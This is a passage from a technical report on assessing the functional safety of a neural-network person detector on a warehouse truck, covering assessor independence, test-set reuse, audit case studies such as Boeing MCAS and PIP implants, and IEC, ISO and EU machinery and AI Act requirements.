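1. after the risk assessment and the safety requirements specification
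2. after the design
3. after installation and validation, before the hazard is present
4. after some experience of operation
5. after a modification, or before the system is taken out of use

Only the third stage is mandatory before start-up, according to Lundteigen, and operators often plan only that one. The 61508 Association points out that leaving all assessment until then saves no work and produces findings too late to prevent wasted effort. If an assessor notices at the first stage that the truck's specification does not mention crouching people, the developers can add them to the filming plan, but by the third stage they may have to retrain the network and repeat their tests.

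Assessors first agree a plan with the managers responsible for safety, covering the scope, the documents, and the assessors' competence and independence. Under IEC's 1997 draft, assessors have access to everyone involved in the work and to all relevant information, hardware and software. In the process the 61508 Association suggests, the project team appoints a contact person, who gathers evidence for each item on the assessors' checklist. The assessors read the evidence, list what is unclear, question the team, write a report and discuss it with the team.

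She typically samples the hazard studies, the requirements specification, the reliability calculations and the staff's training records. The truck's assessor might pick one hazard, a person crouching beside a pallet, and trace it through the hazard analysis, the specification, the training images and the track trials. Lundteigen's sample checklist covers whether someone has calculated the response time for each hazard and whether the design limits common-cause failures. The truck's assessor could ask who measured the 0.3-second delay and on which floors the team tested the brakes.

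A small sample can miss a few bad records. Suppose the developers report 3,000 failure-free approaches but have wrongly marked ten failures as successes. An assessor who watches 100 recordings chosen at random has a 29 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the ten. She would have to watch about 775 for a 95 per cent chance. These figures do not apply if the contact person picks the recordings.

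Because an assessment takes only a few days, most assessors judge the developers' evidence and do not repeat the tests. Sammarco and Fries recommend a compromise in which the assessor selects some of the verification and validation tests and watches the manufacturer run them.

Nunns, who works for the equipment maker ABB, explains the assessor's possible verdicts. Rejection means the evidence is so thin that the assessors seriously doubt the system is safe enough. The team must then act urgently and face a new assessment. Qualified acceptance means some evidence is missing and must be supplied by an agreed deadline, but the gap need not have a material effect on safety. Common reasons are that the client never formally approved key documents, the requirements specifications are weak, or the reliability data for bought-in parts is doubtful. Anyone who relies on a qualified acceptance therefore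 needs the list of open points as well as the verdict.

Sammarco and Fries sort shortcomings into missing, insufficient and inappropriate evidence. A recall of 0.9 would be inappropriate evidence that the truck fails on at most one demand in 100,000.

The 61508 Association sees assessment as a collaboration between the assessor and the team, and suggests that an assessor who meets a defensive reaction may need to be less critical and more helpful. Nunns warns that teams may draw assessors into discussions about costs, deadlines and detailed corrections, and would allow advice only where it cannot compromise independence. His caution seems right for the truck, because an assessor who suggests how to fix the detector will later have to judge her own suggestion.

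### What a learned component adds

In conventional software, an assessor can trace a requirement to the lines of code that implement it. A trained network has no specific lines of code for detecting people who crouch, so the assessor relies much more on tests of its behaviour, and it matters more who controls those tests.

She needs test data that the developers have never seen. She might film people in another warehouse and keep the recordings secret. Her test can be far too small to confirm the developers' claim and still refute it. Suppose they claim at most one failure in 1,000 demands, and she stages 300 new approaches that match the specified use. If the truck never failed, the test would support a claim of only about one failure in 100. But three failures would be strong evidence against the developers' claim, because a truck that failed on one demand in 1,000 would fail three or more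 times in only about one such test in 280.

The truck's assessor also needs to control the test conditions. If the developers know that a dummy in blue overalls will cross from the left, they can prepare for it. Kidd and Spivey suspected that carmakers whose systems did worse with unfamiliar clothing had done something similar. The assessor could choose the clothes, posture and lighting on the day, within the specification, and use several different dummies.

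Access to the network lets her search for weaknesses instead of waiting for them to appear. She can run it on thousands of her own recordings overnight, then stage the scenes in which it only just detected someone. She should also take a digital fingerprint of the network file, a short code that changes if the network does, so she can later check that the trucks on sale use the version she tested.

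Failure records are just as valuable. They should show which people earlier versions missed, which trials the team discarded and why, and how many versions the team tried on the same test data, because a good score can't be interpreted without that number.

### How repeated tuning wears out a test set

Suppose developers film 1,000 approaches, and the truck fails in ten. They add those ten recordings to the training data, retrain the network and rerun the test on the same 1,000 recordings, this time without a failure. If these were 1,000 fresh approaches, the result would give 95 per cent confidence that the truck fails in fewer than one approach in 334. But the network may have learned only to recognise those ten people, and the truck may still fail in one new approach in 100. At that failure rate, it would have about a one in 23,000 chance of completing 1,000 fresh approaches without a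 failure.

Developers can make a test set unreliable by reusing it, even if they never train on it. A truck that fails on one demand in 1,000 has a 5 per cent chance of passing a test of 2,995 demands. If developers try 20 equally bad versions, and their results are statistically independent, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one passes. Developers who keep changing the network until it passes can produce this result without intending to deceive anyone.

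An assessor can allow for this by limiting the number of attempts in advance and revealing only whether each version passed. The developers then choose their second version knowing only that the first failed, their third knowing only that two failed, and so on. In effect the list of 20 versions is fixed from the start. To keep the total chance of passing a bad one at or below 5 per cent, she allows each attempt 0.25 per cent:

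n = ln(0.0025) ÷ ln(0.999) ≈ 5,989 demands

Twenty attempts therefore need only twice as many demands as one attempt. This calculation fails if the developers learn which approaches went wrong, because they can then adapt the network to those approaches. But they need that information to make the truck safer, so the assessor may decide to give them the recordings of the failures and film new approaches for the next attempt.

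Reusing test data does not always do much damage. Networks lost accuracy on Recht and colleagues' new ImageNet test set, but those with the best scores on the original images lost less than the others. If years of tuning to the original images had caused most of the loss, those networks should have lost the most. But that result concerns averages over thousands of errors. The safety claim for the truck depends on a handful of failures, and fitting the network to ten recordings can remove all of those failures from the test.

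### Auditors paid by the plants they inspect

Researchers can't easily test whether being paid by the client changes a functional safety assessor's judgement, because nobody knows the true failure rate to compare the verdict with. The question is easier to study for pollution measurements, because a second team can measure the same chimney again.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues did this in a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, in western India, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had chosen and paid private auditors, who were supposed to measure pollution in three seasons of the year. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their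 certification. These safeguards were strong on paper, but plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than the estimated cost of a proper audit at most plants. Some auditors evidently did not take all the readings.

The experiment covered 473 plants, and the researchers chose at random which ones would move to a new system. 3ie, a research funder that supported the trial, gives their number as 233. The new system made four changes:

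- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee that covered the measurements and left a modest profit.
- Independent engineers made unannounced return visits to check a random 20 per cent of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with these back-checks.

Towards the end, the same engineers also made unannounced visits to plants under the old system. Under that system, 29 per cent of audit results falsely showed a plant within the legal limit, many of them only just below it. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or 80 per cent. Plants under the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants made the biggest reductions, since an honest report exposed them to the harshest penalties, which the regulator kept for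 plants far above the limit.

Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one. This is strong evidence that incentives, and not just better hiring, improved the reporting. It also shows that certification and rotation had achieved little while clients still chose and paid the auditors.

Because the four changes were introduced together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues have some evidence, though not from random assignment, that the bonus for accuracy helped separately. They also caution that results may differ in other industries and countries. Functional safety differs because an engineer can check a pollution reading in one visit, but nobody can measure a failure rate of one in 100,000 that quickly.

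The system could still work for the individual trials an assessor reports. A fund that all truck makers pay into could assign an assessor by lot and pay a fixed fee, and a second laboratory could repeat a random fifth of the trials. If an assessor invented the results of ten trials, the laboratory would have an 89 per cent chance of repeating at least one of them. The laboratory would need to use the same version of the network under the same conditions, or an innocent difference in results could look like fraud. Random assignment also requires enough competent assessors to choose from, and few people may know both functional safety and neural networks well. IIHS keeps its funding separate from carmakers in a simpler way, by having insurers pay for its tests.

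### Boeing's engineers as the regulator's representatives

Regulators often lack the staff and specialised knowledge to check everything themselves. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) therefore authorises some employees of aircraft makers to approve work on its behalf. This partly answers the objection that outsiders know less than developers, but the maker still pays these employees.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, a new flight-control function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. In 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from ten aviation authorities and NASA, found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS and was too little involved to assess Boeing's work on it independently. The panel also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing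 employees who acted for the FAA.

During development, Boeing made MCAS much more powerful and extended it to low speeds. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not sent certification documents detailing this change to the FAA. FAA flight-test staff knew of the change, but key certification engineers said they did not. An assessment of the earlier, weaker design therefore gave little assurance about the aircraft that entered service.

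The same year, a committee of the US House of Representatives reported that a test pilot in Boeing's simulator had taken more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and had called the result catastrophic. In its safety analysis, Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond in about 4 seconds. Some of the FAA's representatives at Boeing knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that the FAA had received the result. The committee also cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 per cent of the representatives who responded reported undue pressure and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

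The crashes show that technical knowledge inside the company is not enough if the people who have it can't pass it on freely. For the truck, this is a reason to give the assessor the raw failure records and let her talk to the engineers without their manager in the room. The crashes don't show that delegation always fails, because they had several causes and the FAA had delegated approvals for decades while flying became much safer. A December 2020 law gave the FAA a say in who represents it and prohibited interference with its representatives. The law addresses the pressure directly, but nobody has measured how far it has improved safety decisions.

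### Certified implants with the wrong silicone

Assessment by a separate company did not prevent fraud at Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. TÜV Rheinland, whose white paper on the truck standard appears earlier, assessed PIP's quality system, and its approval allowed PIP to sell the implants throughout the European Union. For years PIP filled most of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel in its approved design. French inspectors discovered this in 2010, after surgeons noticed an unusual number of ruptures. About 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants.

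TÜV Rheinland visited PIP's factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment. Before the visits, PIP hid the evidence that it was using unapproved silicone, and it falsified its records. TÜV Rheinland did not examine PIP's business records or have implants tested. One patient later argued in court that delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the unapproved silicone.

A French criminal court convicted PIP's founder of fraud in 2013 and treated TÜV Rheinland as one of his victims. Civil courts disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. A court in Toulon held it liable in 2013, an appeal court reversed that decision in 2015, and a Paris appeal court found negligence in 2021. In 2017 the European Court of Justice ruled that the law then in force did not generally require bodies like TÜV Rheinland to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business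 records, but that they had to act if evidence suggested that a device might not meet the requirements.

Liability gives an assessor a reason to look harder, but if courts judge her by what she agreed to check, it also gives her a reason to agree to check less. The years of litigation over PIP suggest that liability is a slow and uncertain remedy. TÜV Rheinland's official authorisation to do this work did not prevent the fraud either. European rules now require surprise visits to makers of such devices at least once every five years. These visits make it harder to hide materials, but it is not known how many frauds they have prevented.

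Surgeons and patients had no practical way to check the gel, so they relied on the mark on the product. Warehouse owners are in a similar position with a truck's detector, and a certificate may make them less watchful. The certificate may also cover less than they think. Nunns notes that a supplier's assessment may cover only the part it delivers, such as the controller, and not the sensors or brakes. Sammarco and Fries recommend assessing a particular make and model of machine at a particular mine. A warehouse owner could ask for the same, and for the report to list the network's version and the floors, clothing and lighting assumed.

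The truck maker could also ship something other than what the assessor approved, perhaps only because a team released a new network without telling her. She can guard against this by visiting a customer's warehouse unannounced, picking a truck at random, comparing its network's fingerprint with the one in her report, and repeating some of the trials.

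## What standards and laws require of learned safety functions

An assessor needs written requirements to judge the truck against. They can come from a general standard such as IEC 61508, a standard for one industry or a law. These sources differ in what evidence a developer must produce, whether they set a failure rate and who has to check the result. Several are changing in late 2026, so the assessor also has to know which ones already apply.

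### What IEC 61508 permits

Lundteigen's course text says that IEC 61508 does not permit AI, but the tables in the 2010 edition are slightly more lenient. Part 3, on software, grades development techniques for each SIL. Its only row on AI, "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", is graded neutral at SIL 1 and "not recommended" at SIL 2, 3 and 4. A developer who still wants to use the technique must justify it during safety planning and agree the reasons with the assessor.

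The row also applies only to software that predicts or corrects faults while a system runs. Read literally, the standard discourages that use of AI but has no row for a network that detects people, as the truck's does.

In practice Lundteigen is nearly right, because developers earn a SIL partly by applying the techniques in the other rows, and some of these hardly work for a network. ISO/IEC TR 5469, in the edition from the Bureau of Indian Standards, reviews Part 3 row by row. Many techniques carry over, including interface testing and fault tree analysis. The difficult ones include:

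- Traceability. It needs a complete list of requirements, and nobody can easily turn "detect all pedestrians" into one. TR 5469 gives a person in a wheelchair as an example of the cases such a list has to include.
- Coding rules. Programmers can apply them to the libraries that run a network, but hardly to the trained network itself.
- Structural coverage. Tests should run every statement and branch of a program. A network performs much the same multiplications on every image, so one photograph of an empty aisle may run most of its code without testing whether it can find anyone.
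- Formal proof. Engineers can prove properties of parts of the system, but hardly of the whole.

The British engineering institution IET concludes in *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) that developers cannot show that AI follows conventional good practice, so they need alternative safety arguments. Where no accepted standard exists, they can argue from first principles, and the IET recommends extra caution if the consequences could be severe. It also warns that following its guidance may not be enough to comply with the law.

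### The third edition

The third edition of IEC 61508 will deal with AI more directly, using three technology classes from TR 5469. Developers can build and review class I software using existing safety standards. For class II, those standards are not enough, but developers can meet the safety requirements with additional methods. For class III, no known methods are sufficient. One product can contain more than one class. The truck's C++ libraries could be class I, while deep learning models are more likely to be class II or III, according to TR 5469.

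Under IEC's 2025 draft of Part 1, the standard applied to class I software, and to class II software only together with ISO/IEC TS 22440, the successor to TR 5469. Part 1 did not apply to class III algorithms, though a note allowed a SIL for the hardware that runs them. IEC's draft of Part 3 listed all three classes without the TS 22440 condition, so the two drafts were not fully consistent.

IEC registered the final draft of IEC 61508 Part 3 on 1 June 2026, and the vote on Part 1 closed in November. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The 2010 edition applies until then. The new edition will probably contain few detailed rules for networks, since IEC describes the change in Part 1 as a clarification of scope with references to outside guidance.

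### Methods without a pass mark

TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains information but no requirements for a truck maker to comply with. Its main practical tool combines the technology class with a usage level. The truck's detector is at level A1 because it makes decisions automatically within a safety function. AI that only runs diagnostics in the safety system is at A2, and AI that helps engineers develop the system is at B1 or B2. A route planner that changes how often people are in the truck's path is at C, and AI that engineers have fully isolated from the safety function is at D.

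The report's example table allows learning during operation only at level D. At every other level, developers must finish training before the system enters service. A truck that adjusts its own detector each night would therefore fall outside the scheme, however well it performed.

For class II components, TR 5469 divides the work into collecting data, learning from it, and producing outputs. At each stage, developers choose the properties they need, the methods that will demonstrate them, and the criteria for accepting the results. For data collection, the truck's developers might require images of crouching people, count them by lighting level, and accept the collection if it has at least 500 at each level. The 500 is only an example, since TR 5469 doesn't supply such numbers. Developers have to justify their own numbers in an overall argument that the system meets a general risk criterion,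 such as being at least as safe as the system it replaces.

Five hundred images per lighting level may be a sensible minimum for training, but no formula converts that number into a failure rate of one missed stop in 100,000 demands. TR 5469 includes probabilistic testing among the applicable methods. Developers would define a target probability, a test set for measuring it, and a systematic specification for that set. This is sound advice, but the developer and assessor still have to decide how many demands are enough.

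ISO and IEC plan to publish TS 22440 in three parts: requirements, guidance and examples. As a technical specification, it can set requirements, but its subject is still too unsettled for a full international standard. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains the examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. If the requirements part is also late, the third edition of IEC 61508 could come out before the document it relies on for class II.

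### How four standards divide the work for cars

The car industry has gone further than most in writing separate standards for different causes of harm. If a car with automatic braking does not stop for a pedestrian, for example, the standards that apply depend on why it did not stop.

| Standard | A failure it addresses | Main evidence | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2018) | A memory fault corrupts the camera image | Hardware analysis, controlled development, tests | Rates for random hardware failures, none for software |
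| ISO 21448 (2022) | Nothing has broken, but low sun hides the pedestrian | Search for triggering conditions, tests of known and unknown scenarios | The developer sets the acceptance criteria |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | The training images contained too few crouching people | Safety requirements for the AI, data records, an assurance argument | The developer sets the targets |
| UL 4600 (2020, later revised) | A driverless car has no safe response when its sensors are dirty | A safety case for the whole vehicle and its operation | No general pass mark |

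ASIL D, the strictest grade in ISO 26262, sets a target of fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous random hardware failures per hour. A carmaker could meet this target with a detector that misses every pedestrian wearing reflective strips, because the misses are not hardware failures. ISO 21448 covers these misses in principle, as insufficiencies of the intended function. The developer must then decide what rate of harm is acceptable and work out how much testing would demonstrate it, using the kind of calculation that gave 299,572 demands for the truck.

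ISO/PAS 8800 supplements both standards for the learned part. Developers use it to derive requirements for the network and its data from a vehicle-level safety goal, and then to argue that the evidence shows these requirements are met. UL 4600 requires a safety case, a structured argument in which each claim rests on evidence, and lists topics the case must cover. It was written for vehicles without a human driver, and its topics include maintenance, remote staff and the company's response to incidents. An independent assessor checks whether the case is complete and well supported.

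None of the four sets a maximum rate of missed pedestrians, which is reasonable because a tolerable rate depends on speed, exposure and the vehicle's other protections. But two carmakers can follow the same standards and aim for very different levels of safety, so an assessor has to check the developer's chosen target as closely as the test results.

Laws differ on whether anyone outside the company must check a vehicle before it is sold. In the United States, carmakers certify for themselves that new vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the regulator can investigate later. In the European Union, an approval authority must approve a vehicle type before sale.

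### Learning assurance in aviation

Aviation authorities approve a design before it carries passengers, and their numerical targets apply to the aircraft's functions. EASA has spent several years adapting this system to machine learning. Its 2024 concept paper describes "learning assurance", a development process with added steps for managing data, training a model and checking how well it performs on new inputs. In November 2025 EASA proposed its first detailed rules for trustworthy AI and opened them to comment.

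The proposal starts with AI that assists people or works alongside them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. The No Entry sign alert is an example of assistance. Learning assurance could provide evidence that the alert's network meets the requirements Pai derived, but it would not correct his assumption that misses are independent.

SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for the aviation industry, formed a joint group to produce a process standard for learned functions, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. It concentrates on models that engineers train before installation and then keep fixed. Such a standard gives manufacturers and regulators an agreed list of steps and records, and regulators can accept it as one way of meeting their rules. Like DO-178C for conventional software, it mainly covers the development process, so following it does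 not by itself yield a failure rate.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

The warehouse truck is machinery, not a car or an aircraft, so it must comply with *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, if its maker sells it in the European Union on or after 20 January 2027. Trucks already on the market under the older Machinery Directive can remain on sale.

The Machinery Regulation's essential health and safety requirements are binding but broad. Faults and logic errors in a control system must not lead to hazardous situations. The manufacturer must allow for reasonably foreseeable misuse and set the limits of each safety function in the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings in a way that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase. The regulation specifies no failure rate for these requirements. If the state of the art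 does not allow a manufacturer to meet every objective, the design must come as close as possible.

Numerical targets, such as performance level d for person detection, come from harmonised standards, which are European standards that the Commission has listed for this purpose. A manufacturer who follows one gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities assume the machine meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

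For most machines the manufacturer checks its own work and applies the CE mark. Annex I lists the exceptions. Part A has six categories for which an outside assessment is compulsory, as the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023) explains. Two of them concern machine learning:

- Point 5 covers safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform safety functions.
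- Point 6 covers machines with such systems built in, if nobody has sold those systems separately. The outside assessment then covers only the learned system.

The outside assessor is a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated for this work. It can examine a sample design, approve the manufacturer's full quality system or verify a single machine. It must refuse a certificate if the product does not meet the essential requirements.

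### Does a frozen network evolve?

The truck's developers train its network in advance and then freeze it. The Machinery Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so the developers cannot be sure whether Part A applies, which determines who has to check the detector.

| How the detector reaches the market | If a frozen network is self-evolving | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier sells it separately as a safety component | Notified body (Part A, point 5) | Self-assessment, but only if harmonised standards or common specifications cover all the relevant requirements (Part B, point 15) |
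| The truck maker builds it into its own truck | Notified body for the detector (Part A, point 6) | Probably self-assessment, because ordinary pallet trucks are not on the list |

A separate supplier may gain little from the narrow reading. Part B includes all devices that detect people, and a supplier can avoid a notified body only if suitable standards cover the whole device. With no harmonised standard for the learned part, the supplier would need a notified body under either reading. The narrow reading matters much more for a truck maker that builds its own detector, because it could remove the outside check.

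Intertek (2025) argues for the broad reading, in which the law addresses a system's capability to adapt through learning, whether or not that learning ends before sale. It argues that the hard-to-predict behaviour that worries regulators comes from training, and that freezing the network does not remove it. Intertek would include networks trained by trial and error and then frozen. It sells AI assurance and help with the Machinery Regulation, so the broad reading would also bring it customers.

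The criteria for Part A give this argument some support. A category with a serious inherent risk belongs there if, for example, harmonised standards are lacking or the methods for assessing a new technology's risks are uncertain. Both problems arise with a frozen network, which no longer learns. One worry behind the reform was that manufacturers might be unable to assess machine learning fully before sale, and that worry applies equally to frozen networks.

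The Machinery Regulation's wording favours the narrow reading of "self-evolving", which covers only systems that change after sale. A frozen network gives the same output for the same image in its fifth year as on its first day, so it's hard to say what has evolved. The Regulation also requires manufacturers to consider hazards that may arise during a machine's life from an "intended evolution" of its behaviour, which fits a system that changes after sale. And if legislators had wanted to cover all machine learning, they could have left out "self-evolving".

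On balance, the narrow reading fits the text better, although the broad one is closer to the law's purpose. According to the *MEG meeting minutes* (2025), the Commission told its machinery experts that it can help with examples and best practice, but that only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. A truck maker that relies on the narrow reading and loses in court could have a whole fleet on the market without the required certificate. Paying for an outside assessment is safer, and the detector needs one for technical reasons anyway.

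### How machinery left the AI Act's main regime

The EU's AI Act of 2024 would have added a second set of rules. It places detailed duties on makers of high-risk AI, which includes certain safety components. These duties apply directly to products under the laws listed in Section A of the Act's Annex I. For products under Section B laws, such as cars and aircraft, the EU incorporates comparable requirements into each industry's rules.

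The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), part of the Digital Omnibus package, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It moved machinery from Section A to Section B of Annex I of the AI Act. As a result, only a few of the Act's provisions still apply to high-risk AI in machinery, including the rule that classifies it as high-risk. The amendment does not change the list in Annex I of the Machinery Regulation, so third-party assessment of self-evolving safety components remains compulsory from January 2027.

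The Commission must now write the missing requirements into the Machinery Regulation. It will do this through delegated acts, detailed rules that Parliament or the Council can veto within two months, or four if they extend the period. The acts must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect these parts of the AI Act:

- the requirements for risk management, data quality, documentation, logging, instructions, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity
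- the duties to run a quality management system and keep logs
- the duties to monitor products after sale and report serious incidents

In the meantime, if a manufacturer follows harmonised standards written for the AI Act, authorities will presume that its product meets the corresponding machinery requirements. IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* adds that the EU envisages a separate request for standards on AI in machinery.

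The 2026 law also narrows the AI Act's definition of a safety component. A component now performs a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software that only assists the user, saves time or improves efficiency does not perform a safety function. The definition still includes any component whose failure would endanger people, so a manufacturer could not avoid the definition just by selling emergency braking as driver assistance.

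The dispute over whether frozen networks are self-evolving may also affect how the AI Act classifies them. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, a safety component in an Annex I product is high-risk only if the product must undergo third-party assessment. If a frozen detector is not self-evolving and its maker can assess it alone, it may not be high-risk, and the new requirements of 2028 would then not apply to it.

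### The arguments over the move

Manufacturers wanted to avoid preparing two sets of evidence for one machine. A truck maker under both laws would have had to combine two regimes of risk management, documentation and conformity assessment for the same detector. The machinery industry argued that simpler rules would help European competitiveness, and lawmakers accepted that the two laws might overlap. Parliament approved the package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release, lists "no overlapping rules" for machinery among the package's main results. There is also a technical argument for the move, since a person detector is only useful together with brakes, speed limits and floor conditions, which machinery rules already cover.

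Writing for the European Trade Union Confederation, Ståhl and Romani (2026) make the case against it in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*. They describe a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes. The driver brakes just in time, but has no record that would show whether the sensors, the training data or the AI was at fault. They argue that the AI Act already had ways of avoiding duplicate work. The preamble to the 2026 law confirms this by listing three provisions that let companies combine AI checks with their existing procedures.

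Their main worry is that nobody knows how completely the Commission will transfer the safeguards. Standards can serve as a stopgap, but they cannot create a protection that the law does not contain. The objection is fair because the rules are unfinished, and it can be resolved only by the text of the delegated acts.

The Machinery Regulation does have some AI-specific obligations for self-evolving systems, contrary to their claim that it has no equivalent ones. These include a duty to record data on safety-related decisions and keep it for a year. But the records serve only to demonstrate conformity when a national authority requests them, so the forklift driver or a safety representative would have no right to them under that rule. If a frozen network is not self-evolving, this duty does not apply to it.

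They also blame the move for leaving workers without safeguards until 2028, but most of that delay comes from another change in the same law, which postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties for all Annex I products to 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned. Machinery would have had to wait until then even if it had stayed in Section A. If the Commission meets its deadline and transfers everything, the move will add no delay. Either way, for just over 18 months after January 2027, the Machinery Regulation will apply to trucks without the additional AI requirements.

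The move also affects who does the checking. The AI Act now lists codes for the technologies a notified body is competent to assess, including AI that processes images and video. A body that assesses machinery needs a designation under the Machinery Regulation but doesn't need one of these codes. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, calls that regulation the primary framework for AI safety functions in machines. Truck makers should ask what experience a notified body has with neural networks, because its designation may not show this.

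Neither the AI Act nor the Machinery Regulation would require a truck maker to give the warehouse owner a probability of failure on demand (PFD). The AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and a statement of the accuracy achieved. If the Commission copies these requirements into the Machinery Regulation unchanged, the maker could declare a recall of 0.98 without saying how often the truck fails to stop.

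### What a certificate attests

Certifiers already sell several services for AI. Intertek offers an assurance programme called AI², and certification bodies audit companies against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation. The German TÜV companies have a joint programme due in 2027. These services may be useful, but a buyer can easily mistake one kind of certificate for another.

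| The certifier examined | The certificate supports | It leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer's training and exam | The engineer knows the subject | Whether any product is safe |
| A company's management system | The company has suitable procedures | Whether it built this truck well |
| A computer that runs networks | The hardware controls its own faults up to a given SIL | Whether the network finds people |
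| A tool that converts a trained network into a program | The tool is fit for that use | Whether the original network was right |
| The complete safety function | The function meets its requirements in the stated conditions | Other versions and conditions |

TR 5469 gives an example of the fourth kind when it describes Nvidia's TensorRT as certified. TensorRT is a program that converts trained models into a form suitable for running on a machine. If the original network overlooks crouching people, the converted network will too, even if the conversion is perfect.

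Hardware certificates can lead to the same mistake. Suppose the truck's computer is certified for SIL 2 and 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, which is 1 per cent of the truck's allowance. If the network misses one person in 1,000 and there is a demand every ten hours, the misses alone cause 10⁻⁴ dangerous failures per hour, or 100 times the allowance. The computer's certificate is still correct because it doesn't cover the network's misses.

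Certificates for single parts often state a systematic capability, on a scale from 1 to 4 that matches the SILs. This rating describes how well the development process kept systematic faults out of the part, provided engineers use the part as its manual specifies. It is a condition for using the part in a function with the matching SIL, not a measured failure rate. IEC says the third edition will distinguish more clearly between the SIL a function needs and the systematic capability a part has achieved. Under the 2025 draft, applying the standard to part of a safety function does not give that part a final SIL.

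It is unclear whether any certifier has accepted a SIL claim for a trained network itself, rather than for the hardware, the tools or a conventional guard around it. The rules do not prevent this, but under the 2010 edition a certifier would have to accept alternatives to the techniques that do not suit networks, and under the third edition a class II network would need the additional methods in TS 22440. A buyer who sees "SIL 2" on an AI product therefore needs to know which part the certifier examined and whether the failure rate on the certificate includes the network's own misses.

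## Keeping the evidence valid after changes and in service

Even a certificate for the complete safety function covers only one version of the truck in one set of conditions, and both can change after the sale. Each change below affects the number of demands on the function, how those demands divide among the conditions, or the chance of failure in each condition.

| Change | What it alters | Evidence that usually still holds |
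|---|---|---|
| Developers retrain the network | Chance of failure, possibly in every condition | Brake tests |
| A technician fits a different model of camera | Chance of failure, because the images differ | Brake tests |
| The truck moves to another warehouse | Shares of the conditions, and perhaps new conditions | Results for conditions that occur in both places |
| The season changes | Shares of glare, dim light and wet floors | Results for each condition |
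| Staff get used to the truck | Number and kind of demands | Results for each condition |
| Brakes wear and the lens gets scratched | Stopping distance and image quality | The network's results on clean images |

Changes in people's behaviour are easy to overlook because the truck itself has not changed. If workers learn that it always stops and start walking in front of it, demands on the safety function might rise tenfold, and dangerous failures per hour would rise with them.

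### Follow-up of conventional equipment

Lundteigen describes how operators use the results of proof tests, the regular tests assumed in the formula λT/2. Staff record every failure, whether they find it in a test, through an alarm or by chance during other work. A specialist identifies the dangerous failures that the equipment did not report itself, and regularly recalculates their rate and the PFD. The operator tests more often if the PFD is too high, and may test less often if it is lower than required.

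Suppose a site has 20 chains like the one that protects the tank and tests each of them every six months. At the assumed rate of 0.000002 failures per hour, the engineers should find about 1.8 hidden dangerous failures in five years. If they find four, the estimated rate is 4 ÷ 876,000 hours, or 0.0000046 per hour. The PFD is then 0.01, twice the tank's limit, and testing every three months would halve it to 0.005. Four failures could be bad luck, since the original rate would produce at least that many about one time in ten. But the operator can test more often straight away while investigating the cause.

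The operator also reviews every proposed change to the function. Lundteigen notes that even a new pressure setting may require the team to revise the hazard analysis. In the process industry, the functional safety assessment must be repeated during operation, for example every five years.

### What a proof test misses in a network

Any test object will reveal a dead sensor, but a learned blind spot affects only some people, so a test can miss it. The truck may stop every morning for a technician in plain overalls and still hit a colleague wearing reflective strips.

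For a function with both kinds of fault, the PFD is roughly

PFD ≈ λT / 2 + sum of wᵢ × fᵢ

The first term covers hidden hardware faults, and the second covers the network's misses in each condition. In the earlier example, reflective strips added 0.001 to the second term. Testing daily instead of yearly would divide the first term by 365 but leave that 0.001 unchanged.

Known test objects are still useful for finding a misaligned camera, a scratched lens or worn brakes. They are more informative if technicians record the distance at which the network first detects the dummy. If this was 6 metres at installation and is now 4.5, something has changed, even though the truck still stops in time. Testing with dummies in varied clothes and postures covers more of the specification, but only for weaknesses that somebody already suspects.

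Technicians can also replay stored recordings through the truck's computer. A frozen network should give the same outputs as when it was approved, so a difference suggests a damaged file, the wrong version or a faulty processor. Because the outputs should stay the same, replaying the original recordings will never reveal a new blind spot. Developers have to keep adding cases, such as last month's near misses, and people have to label them. Replay also doesn't test the camera or the brakes.

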